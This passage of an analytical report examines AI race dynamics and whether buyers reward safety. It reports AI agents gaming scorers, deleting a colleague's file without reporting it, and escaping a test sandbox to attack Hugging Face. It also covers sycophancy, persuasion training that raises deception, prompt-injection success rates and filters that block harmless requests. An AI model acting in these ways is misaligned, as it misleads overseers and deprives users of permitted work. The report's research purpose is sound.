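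It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. The only detailed test of this used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that is not in the table. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but could work out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. Stronger models may well do better, but a sensible-looking series of moves does not prove that they do.

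Two of the AI models also played in groups of three, four and five. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither rate rose steadily with group size, although most formal models predict a steady rise when competitors join a race. These results are a poor test of that prediction, because adding players also changes the payoffs. If everyone plays Safe, each player earns 1 point a round in a group of two, earns nothing in a group of four, and loses 0.2 points in a group of five.

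The larger groups also show why the effect of falling behind is hard to measure. With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. With an executive fond of risk, it played Unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). Pham and colleagues suspect this is because players who often choose Unsafe tend to end up in the lead. The same problem affects the human data, in which winners played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

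### From the game to real companies

Participants in the human experiment competed for a prize worth £2 and could earn at most £5 on top of a £2 fee. People with careers at stake might be more careful, or they might cut more corners.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied biologists who race to be the first to publish the structure of a protein. The most promising structures attracted more competition than the least promising ones, and scientists finished them more than two months faster but at lower quality (by about 0.7 standard deviations). The pattern was weaker among publicly funded groups that cared less about being first. In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a project seemed, and researchers who thought it very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the race game. Later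 teams eventually made up most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again, which was expensive, but an AI developer may not get a second try after a serious accident.

The game also has no customers. Safe play earns less in every round by design, and two players who both choose Unsafe earn twice as much per round as two who both choose Safe. In Tsoy's model, by contrast, competition for customers generally leads the companies that deploy AI to invest more in safety than would maximize their industry's profit. If customers in the game paid a premium of 1.4 points for Safe play, Safe and Unsafe would be equally profitable in any single round, whatever the rival did. But the premium would add up to less than 13 points over nine rounds, and half a step can decide who gets the 100-point prize. To change the result, customers' preferences would have to affect who wins the race or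 make winning worth less.

The game also has no law and no third party who could be hurt. A setback harms only the player who took the risk, and only if that player wins or ties, whereas in most of the formal models a disaster ruins everyone, including those who were careful. The game therefore cannot show how people treat risks to others. They might take more risks if someone else would be harmed, or fewer if they feared a lawsuit.

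*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 role-playing games in which teams acted as AI companies and governments and could negotiate. In at least ten games, most players worked in AI development or governance. Companies usually ended up racing, and they often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Cooperation was hard to achieve without pressure from a government, and deception was common even after an agreement. These findings are the recollections of three people who ran the games and helped design them, and who had filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43. The game was also designed so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted, so the racing itself is unsurprising.

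Despite these gaps, the experiments add to the formal models, because people in the race game seem to copy one another. Developers in Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot do this, since they choose their level of safety only once. In the game, one player's Unsafe move can lead a rival who was content to play Safe to choose Unsafe too. This copying could also help a cautious developer, because players were less likely to choose Unsafe after a rival had played Safe. Some real developers have similarly made their restraint conditional, withdrawing safety pledges that rivals did not match.

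The player who is behind may matter most. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the more tempted the runner-up is to overtake, the less careful the leader can be. The race game offers only weak evidence that trailing players take more risks, but professional sport offers better evidence. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, analyzed 3,763 weightlifters at Olympic Games and at world and European championships. Before each lift, athletes announce the weight they will attempt, and a heavier weight is riskier. Athletes in sixth place attempted 1.8 kilograms more than they would have in first place, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Athletes ranked lower than sixth took less risk, and those below 17th took no more than the leader. If AI developers behave at all like this, companies close enough to catch the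 leader are more likely to cut safety than the leader itself or companies too far behind to win.

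## Which safety features buyers pay for

Customers could ease some of the competitive pressure on a careful developer by paying more for its product. But they would have to know which product is safer, and that is hard to tell. A company that tries two agents for a week can compare how well they write code, but it probably won't learn which one would delete a colleague's files once in a thousand tasks.

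### When buyers cannot see safety

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) analyzes markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Its main example is used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad car. The same reasoning applies to AI agents. Suppose that three developers sell equally capable agents, with the invented monthly figures below. Each agent's value to a buyer is net of the damage it is likely to do.

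| Developer | Worth to a buyer | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 100 | 80 |
| Middling | 70 | 60 |
| Careless | 40 | 35 |

If buyers could tell the agents apart, all three developers could sell at a profit. If they can't, the market shrinks step by step:

1. Buyers expect an average agent, worth 70, and will pay no more than that.
2. The careful developer would lose 10 on every sale, so it leaves.
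3. Buyers now expect a middling or a careless agent, worth 55 on average. The middling developer's cost is 60, so it leaves too.
4. Only the careless developer remains, and it sells at up to 40.

An AI developer in this position would be more likely to cut its safety work than to close down. Either way, buyers would end up with careless agents, even though they would have been willing to pay for better ones.

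*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed how the market can recover if sellers can prove their quality. Suppose a safety test is free and reliable, and each developer decides whether to publish its result.

1. While nobody publishes, the price is 70. The careful developer publishes and can charge 100.
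2. Buyers now know that a silent developer is middling or careless, and they offer it 55. The middling developer publishes and can charge 70.
3. Only the careless developer still has a reason to stay silent, so buyers take silence as a sign of carelessness and offer 40.

Economists call this process unraveling. It works without a law, and it rewards developers for improving safety as well as for being honest about it. At these prices, a careless developer would raise its profit from 5 to 20 per sale by doing the same safety work as the careful one.

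The argument fails if developers can game the test. Suppose the middling and careless developers can each spend 10 to train their agents to get the top score without making them any safer. All three scores are then the same, the price falls back to 70, and the careful developer again loses 10 per sale. The careless developer earns 25, five times its profit when the test can't be gamed. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether developers' training simply taught their models to game the benchmarks for alignment, meaning how well a model follows human intentions. Outside testers only partly solve this problem. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the science and independence of the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI increasingly use.

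It also fails if too many buyers never look at the scores. Suppose half pay 70 for any agent. The careful developer then gets an average price of 85 and earns 5 per sale, while the careless one gets 55 and earns 20. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found a similar weakness in the laboratory. People playing sellers tended to hide poor quality, and people playing buyers were not suspicious enough of sellers who disclosed nothing. Many firms may spend too little on AI for studying safety scores to be worth their time. In October 2026, the median firm in Kharazian's data spent $16.32 per employee on AI, whereas the median among the top 1 percent of firms was about $10,200.

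Buyers will not pay more for safety that protects third parties, such as a filter against help with biological weapons, even if a perfect test measures it and everybody reads the results. If the careful agent's only advantage were this kind of safety, all three agents would be worth the same to the buyer, and the careful developer could not recover its extra cost.

### What business customers buy, and why

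Anthropic presents safety as a selling point more often than any other developer, and its share of business customers has grown quickly. Economists at Ramp, a corporate spending company, use its payment records to count the share of its US business customers that pay each developer. These records are a better source on this than surveys funded by developers' investors. The figures below come from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) and *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026), Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026), and Kharazian.

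| Month | Paid Anthropic | Paid OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others because Ramp changed its methods in June 2026 to better track payments to each AI supplier (*How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*). These changes may account for part of OpenAI's apparent recovery. The measure is also crude. Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026* that any payment during the month counts as adoption, so one employee's subscription counts as much as a contract worth millions.

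Between October 2025 and January 2026, the share of firms paying Anthropic rose by 5.2 percentage points. OpenAI's share hardly moved, and the share paying for any AI rose by only 2 points. Most of Anthropic's early gain therefore seems to have come from firms that added Claude to a service they already paid for. These firms may only have wanted a better tool for one job, so their purchases don't show that they judged Anthropic to be safer than their existing supplier.

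Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, calls safety a persuasive selling point. For example, customers of the software company Salesforce, especially in finance and health care, pushed it toward a closer relationship with Anthropic because they felt that Claude was more secure. But Kahn attributes Anthropic's success largely to better performance on the tasks businesses care about. Figma, a design software company, chose Claude for its code generation, and Microsoft chose it for some office features because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better.

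*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 executives at very large companies, conducted for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. Of these companies, 78 percent used OpenAI's models in production and 44 percent used Anthropic's. Anthropic led in software development and data analysis, and the executives consistently attributed its lead to rapid gains in capability. The sample was not random, and an investor in OpenAI has no incentive to advertise a rival's safety record. Still, the answers are consistent with the payment data. In October 2026, engineering teams, which mostly buy coding agents, accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department.

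SpaceXAI's growth is some evidence against the view that business customers reward a developer's overall safety record. The company failed the Future of Life Institute's July assessment, yet the share of Ramp's customers paying it rose by 2.2 percentage points in October, twice Anthropic's rise that month. Kharazian attributes the rise to SpaceXAI's coding tool, a popular agent and the company's large supply of computing power.

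These figures can't isolate the effect of safety on sales, because Anthropic was improving its coding models during the same months it was advertising its caution. A better test would be an event that changed what buyers knew about a developer's safety while its products stayed the same, and something close to that happened in July 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. OpenAI confirmed its involvement on July 21. On August 24, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Ramp's data had shifted in OpenAI's favor. Customers did not visibly leave OpenAI in large numbers, but one event without a comparison group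 proves little, and some customers could not have left within a month even if they wanted to.

### A public test of cheating

Anyone comparing the safety of AI models has had to rely mainly on tests that the developers ran themselves. On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public alternative, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which now covers 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan runs the tests and publishes every score, so developers cannot withhold bad results. It also keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. This makes the tests harder to game, though a developer could still train on similar tasks.

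Faisal describes a benchmark for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The agent might tamper with the scorer, reach its goal in a way that defeats the task's purpose, or cross a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

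| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

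With only 25 scenarios, the exact ranking is uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its gap from the best OpenAI models may be small. The gap between those models and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be due to chance.

A developer's name is a poor guide to how often its models cheat. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as its Claude Opus 5.5. A company that chose an agent by its maker's reputation could easily get the model that cheats more.

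The ranking also changes with the hazard. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives results for prompt injection, or hidden instructions. Two Gemini 4 models did best. Attackers with 15 different attacks had about a 2 percent chance of compromising either of them, compared with 64.7 percent for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A firm whose agent reads email from strangers and a firm whose agent only writes code could sensibly choose different models from the same results, but the unraveling argument assumes that buyers can rank sellers from safest to least safe.

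The tracker also covers safety for third parties. On Gray Swan's test of safeguards against biological misuse, a single attempt to bypass them had a 2.9 percent chance of success with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent with Gemini 4 Neon. This test may be as good as the one for cheating, but a company shopping for an agent has much less reason to look at it.

Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to developers, as Faisal notes. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is relevant when OpenAI's models rank first. A second independent measure would help, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also studied cheating, which it defines as going outside a task's scope or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit. AISI uses a language model to look for cheating in run records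 and treats its rates as lower bounds, because the model misses some cases. Gray Swan and AISI define and detect cheating differently, so their rates are not directly comparable.

Kolter told TechCrunch that he hopes the tracker will encourage a race to the top. It is too early to look for one in the payment data, because the tracker had been public for only four days on December 5.

Customers notice when their agents misbehave. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints from public posts. A language model labeled 622 of them as destructive actions and 217 as reward hacking, and it rated about a fifth of all the complaints as significant or severe. Nobody has verified the events. The complaints can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many tasks went well. But they suggest that customers can punish cheating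 more easily than most safety failures, because the customer suffers the damage, can often see what caused it, and may already have an account with another developer.

### Why the less safe answer can win a vote

Consumers often judge a chatbot one answer at a time. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users compare two anonymous models' answers to their request and vote for the better one. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed nearly 50,000 of these comparisons. A trained classifier separated ethical refusals, where the model declined because a request seemed harmful or improper, from technical ones, where it said it lacked the ability. Ethical refusals won much less often than ordinary answers and less often than technical refusals.

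The voter is also the person who made the request, and presumably wanted it fulfilled. They can see the benefit of a helpful answer immediately, but any harm comes later, may fall on somebody else, and usually isn't visible in the text they are comparing. An answer that does what the user asked can therefore beat a careful refusal of a dangerous request as well as a silly refusal of a harmless one.

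The effect of refusals on a model's overall standing depends on how common they are. If one of two equally good models refuses 2 percent of requests and wins only a tenth of the votes on those requests, it still wins 49.2 percent of all its comparisons. If it refuses 10 percent, it wins 46 percent. A filter that rarely blocks anything barely lowers a model's standing in these comparisons, which gives developers a strong commercial reason to reduce false positives.

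Pasch also found that voters penalized refusals less when the request was clearly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content, and when the refusal was detailed and fitted the request. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated different ways of handling risky requests. Giving general information without usable detail cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. This suggests that part of users' dislike comes from refusals being blunt or unexplained, which a developer can fix without giving dangerous help.

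Flattery is a harder problem because users enjoy it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In one of its two experiments, which had 1,604 participants in total, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

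That is stronger evidence than the Arena votes because the experimenters decided who received flattery. But it measures what people said they would do, not whether they came back a month later, and a user might tire of a chatbot that praises everything. A developer that chose between models by their ratings would still probably pick the flattering one.

OpenAI did something like this in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably eager to please. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the update's training had made new use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened other signals that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but users in a small comparison appeared to like it. OpenAI went ahead with the release, then withdrew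 the update within days.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train models directly to win over an audience. Two small open-weight models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model, playing members of the public, chose the ones it preferred, and El and Zou trained the writers on those choices. They then checked the new texts for false or harmful content. Their headline results were:

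| Task | Gain with the audience | What else increased |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | Disinformation, by 22.3%; populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%; encouragement of harmful behavior, by 16.3% |

This happened even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. The percentages are relative, so some sound worse than they are. A rise of 188.6 percent, for example, would take a rate of 1 percent to just under 3 percent. The customers were simulated and could not demand a refund, warn a friend or sue. The experiment supports the narrow claim that persuasion training can reward falsehood when the audience has no way to check. It cannot show how much falsehood real buyers would tolerate.

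The models that did the writing had only about 8 billion parameters and were weak even by 2025 standards. Research on agents is more relevant to current systems. According to Faisal, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. According to OpenAI, the new model gave flattering answers less than 6 percent of the time on tests designed to provoke them, down from 14.5 percent. Many users were angry. Some said GPT-5 was cold, and others said they had lost a companion. About a day later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying customers would get GPT-4o back.

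The protest was partly a backlash against OpenAI for making its model safer, but the company had changed many things at once and given no notice. On the first day, a fault in the system that chose between versions of GPT-5 made the new model seem less capable than it was, and subscribers complained about tighter limits on use. Nobody can tell from the protest how many people missed the flattery and how many missed a familiar tool that worked.

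The anger also did not show how large the group was. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, it said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates the group's size, because only paying customers could choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty was paying, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had the choice. Even so, they were a small minority, and ChatGPT kept growing, from the 800 million weekly users that Kahn reported in December 2025 to 1.2 billion in 2026. A few devoted customers got OpenAI to reverse a decision in a day, but there is no sign that OpenAI lost much of its market because of the less flattering model.

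### What buyers reward

Business customers pay for safety when they experience it as reliability, such as when an agent does its job without cheating. Kate Jensen, an Anthropic executive, told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to do what they ask. That is a seller's account, but it fits Kahn's report that companies will pay more for even a slight advantage in accuracy on essential tasks.

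Buyers also seem willing to pay for protection of their own data. Over a third of the executives in Wang and colleagues' survey preferred closed models to open ones, partly for data security. When an established supplier offered an AI product, 65 percent preferred it to a newcomer's, citing trust, easy integration and simpler purchasing. Such trust can lead buyers to choose a familiar supplier whether or not its model is safer.

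Demand for well-behaved chatbots may grow as companies use more of them to serve customers. Customer service and support made up 13.3 percent of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department in October 2026, up from 0.8 percent in June. These buyers, like Tsoy's travel agencies, have a reputation to protect. But Kharazian expects many of them to choose cheaper and faster models, so they may not pay much for extra safety.

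Consumers are less reliable buyers of safety features. They accept some refusals of plainly dangerous requests, especially when the refusal is polite and informative, but overall they rate refusals lower and give higher ratings to flattery that leaves them worse off. Some government buyers want fewer restrictions than a developer is willing to accept.

There is almost no evidence that buyers reward developers for protecting third parties. Neither Ramp's payment records nor the executives' answers show customers paying extra for a filter against biological weapons, a delayed launch or a published safety framework. Salesforce's clients in finance and health care come closest, but they wanted a model they felt was secure enough for their own business.

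## What a strict safeguard costs the developer who ships it

Buyers show little sign of paying for filters that protect other people, so a developer that ships a strict one bears the cost itself. Much of that cost comes from blocking harmless requests. The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic explained its choices as it made them and later described some of the costs to investors.

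### Why a strict filter blocks mostly harmless requests

A classifier scores each request for how dangerous it looks, and the developer blocks requests that score above a chosen cutoff. Harmless and dangerous requests can get the same score, since a student and a poisoner may ask the same question about a toxin. If the developer lowers the cutoff, the classifier misses fewer dangerous requests but blocks more harmless ones.

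Let p be the share of all requests that are dangerous, t the share of dangerous requests that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. The share of flagged requests that really are dangerous is then

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

When p is very small, most of the requests the filter blocks are harmless unless f is even smaller. The first row of the table is the earlier invented example of a million requests, 100 of them dangerous. The other rows change the setting and then the classifier.

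| Setting | Dangerous requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Harmless share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (t = 95%, f = 0.1%) | 95 | 1,000 | 91% |
| Strict (t = 99%, f = 1%) | 99 | 10,000 | 99% |
| Strict, with a better classifier (t = 99%, f = 0.15%) | 99 | 1,500 | 94% |

Moving from the moderate to the strict setting stops four more dangerous requests and blocks 9,000 more harmless ones, or 2,250 harmless requests for each dangerous one. If each wrong block costs the developer ten cents in lost business, the developer loses $225 for each extra dangerous request it stops. The public might think that is worth the money, but the developer bears the cost and gets almost none of the benefit. A rival that keeps the moderate setting avoids this cost and may gain some of the annoyed customers.

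The better classifier in the last row has the same catch rate as the strict setting, with 85 percent fewer false positives. Building one takes time, and a developer in a race loses ground to its rivals while it does so.

### Fable 5 from launch to August

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). Anthropic sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, and notified the user. In its launch post, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average.

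That figure counts sessions, and a session can contain many requests. If a classifier wrongly flags one request in 1,000 at random, about 5 percent of sessions with 50 requests will include at least one false positive. Fable 5's false positives were concentrated in biology and chemistry, where the model handed over most requests, so a molecular biologist would trigger the filter all day while many programmers never did. A few heavy customers bring in most of a developer's revenue, so the filter's cost to the developer depends a good deal on whether those customers work in the affected fields.

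Anthropic accepted a broad biology filter on Fable 5 so that it could launch the model sooner. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The broad filter let programmers use Fable 5 in June but in effect left biologists without it. In the month before the launch, Anthropic also moved people from other teams to double the number working on cybersecurity safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

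The filters also complicated independent tests of the model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, saw Fable 5 fall back to a weaker model on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its main index. Testers who used the programming interface got a refusal on flagged tasks unless they switched on the fallback. Suppose the strong model solves 80 percent of tasks, the weaker one solves 70 percent, and the filter flags 8 percent of tasks regardless of difficulty. The strong model then scores 73.6 percent with refusals and 79.2 percent with the fallback. The fallback recovers most of the lost score, and the strong model still doesn't answer the flagged tasks.

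Another safeguard hurt customers who never triggered a filter. Anthropic required 30-day retention of all business traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic concedes that the rule "carries real costs for us with customers". Companies will pay to have their data protected, and Anthropic gave them less of that protection in order to protect third parties.

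The hidden limits on AI research caused the loudest protest, although Anthropic expected them to affect only about 0.03 percent of traffic (Goldman 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). That traffic came from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations, according to Anthropic's safety document, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted. On June 10, a day after the launch, Anthropic apologized and said it would make the limits visible, with flagged requests falling back openly to Opus 4.8.

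Speed was also Anthropic's reason for hiding the safeguards. In Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), the company explains that a visible safeguard takes time because people can probe it, so it has to be more robust. An invisible one can have a narrower target, so Anthropic could ship it quickly with very few false positives. A company spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers, so being open with customers probably had a downside too.

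On June 12, after a reported safeguard failure, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) called this a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic had lost almost three weeks of sales of its best public model.

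Fable 5 returned with a stricter cybersecurity classifier, which Anthropic said would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Coding is Anthropic's strongest area with business customers, so the extra false positives affected the people it most needed to keep satisfied.

Anthropic loosened Claude Fable 5's biology filter in August. By then the overblocking had become a running joke, and some users had seen sessions stop mid-task, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's blocking rules, asked outside and in-house experts for comments, and retrained it. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85 percent, and users could now ask about lab results or symptoms with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design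 still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet really use Fable 5.

By September Anthropic was advertising less intrusive filters. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that it promised 85 percent fewer interventions on medical and biology questions in its updated models and, for some users, roughly 60 percent fewer per session on cybersecurity. The biology figure matches August's and may describe the same improvement. Meanwhile, OpenAI was warning customers that the safeguards on its new Astra model might slow, pause or stop legitimate work. A strict filter costs its developer less when the main rival has one too.

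### Two scores for a biology filter

SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tests how models handle biology requests with a benchmark called BioTIER. Experts with PhD-level knowledge wrote its 542 prompts. The "refuse" score is the share of hazardous prompts that a model refuses. Some of these hazardous prompts cover the most dangerous topics, and others cover risky research that SecureBio thinks verified scientists should be able to do. The "permit" score is the share of harmless and near-boundary biology prompts that the model answers.

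Developers change their filters after a launch, so SecureBio repeats the test. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) gives these results:

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 99%, almost unchanged | 37.3% on October 29, 56.7% on November 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 88.5% in early October, about 80% a month later | 97–99% |
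| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46%, then 74% in a later run | Steady |

In early November, Opus 5.5 let through about one in 100 hazardous prompts, and Grok 4.7 let through about 20. But Opus 5.5 also failed to answer 43 of every 100 harmless prompts, compared with one to three for Grok. These harmless prompts were closer to hazardous ones than most people's questions are, so the results overstate how often an ordinary user gets blocked. A biology teacher comparing the two products would still notice the difference within an hour.

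A developer can lead on either score by giving up the other. A filter that blocked every biology question would score 100 percent on refusals and zero on permitted answers. Adding the two scores puts Grok 4.7 ahead of Opus 5.5, at about 178 to 156, but the sum counts refusing a homework question as equally bad as answering a question about a weapon. There is no neutral way to combine the scores. SpaceXAI's salespeople can truthfully call their model more useful to biologists and Anthropic's can call theirs safer, but only the first claim is likely to win a biologist's business.

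The changes over time are more encouraging, because two developers reduced one kind of error without a matching rise in the other. Opus 5.5's score on harmless prompts rose 19.4 points in a week, and it still refused nearly all the hazardous ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on hazardous prompts rose 28 points while its score on harmless ones held steady, apparently because Google added or tightened a filter outside the model. Grok 4.7's refusal rate on hazardous prompts fell about eight points, and it gained very little on harmless ones because it was already answering almost all of them. SecureBio traced Grok's change to fewer blocks by the system around the model, but it is unclear whether SpaceXAI intended the drop.

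A blocked user can also turn to an open-weight model, so a filter protects the public more when the filtered model is further ahead of those anyone can download. Anthropic's case for its biology filter depends on that gap. Its tests found that Fable 5 could give an attacker help that was unavailable elsewhere.

The gap has been closing in cybersecurity. After the June directive, Anthropic found that many less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do the tasks that had worried the government. In October it said the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Once a freely available model can do what a filter blocks, the filter protects hardly anyone but still irritates customers. The developer then has a good reason to drop that part of the filter and keep only the parts that block abilities nobody else offers.

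### The cost of holding back Mythos

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI criticized Anthropic's approach to AI legislation. Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially and made AI safer, including the biology filter. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports him saying that biologists joke about how strict the filter is and that rivals sometimes use this to sell against Claude. He was directly stating that a filter protecting third parties loses sales, but he is an interested party and gave no figure.

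Anthropic also delayed Mythos. It first had models of this class in February 2026 but did not release one to the public until June, when it had stronger cybersecurity safeguards. In the meantime, only a small group of partners working on cyberdefense could use them. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." OpenAI and others have also restricted cyber-capable models.

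Gan's model gives a rough idea of what this was worth. In it, a year's lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. If the effect grows evenly with time, a four-month lead multiplies the odds by about 1.36, which would turn an even contest into one of 58 to 42. Anthropic probably gave up less than that, because it could still use Mythos for its own research while holding it back from customers. It lost revenue and some of the attention that goes to the leader, but the delay need not have slowed its next model by anything like four months.

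Anthropic may not have been able to make some of the lost sales anyway. It was short of computing power in June and could offer Fable 5 on its subscription plans for only two weeks before charging extra, so it might also have struggled to serve a general release in February.

A less famous delay is closer to what the formal models mean by slowing down. *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company put off training a new frontier model while it strengthened its protection against theft of model weights. No customer lost access, but a delay in training may set a developer in a race back more than a delay in customer access would.

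### Caution as marketing, or as a way to keep an advantage

Some critics doubt that these safeguards are sacrifices. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the hidden limits on AI research greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype meant to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was allowing itself to use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. He argued that the frontier would still advance and that power would become less equal.

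Caution can also serve as advertising, because a buyer who hears that a product is too dangerous for general release also learns that it is very good. In its launch post, Anthropic warned that misuse of Mythos 5's abilities could do serious damage, and said the model had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any in the world.

These readings fit some safeguards better than others. Anthropic loses almost nothing from the limit on AI research, so Howard's objection is strong in that case. Anthropic answered the complaint about secrecy by making the limit visible, but it still decides who may use its best model to build another.

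The biology filter is much harder to explain as self-interest. Drug researchers are potentially valuable customers, and turning them away gives Anthropic no advantage over OpenAI or Google. If the company had only wanted to look responsible, a narrow filter against the most dangerous questions would have been enough, and biologists would not have mocked the company for it. Anthropic also narrowed the filter as soon as it had a more precise classifier, which suggests that it had not wanted the overblocking.

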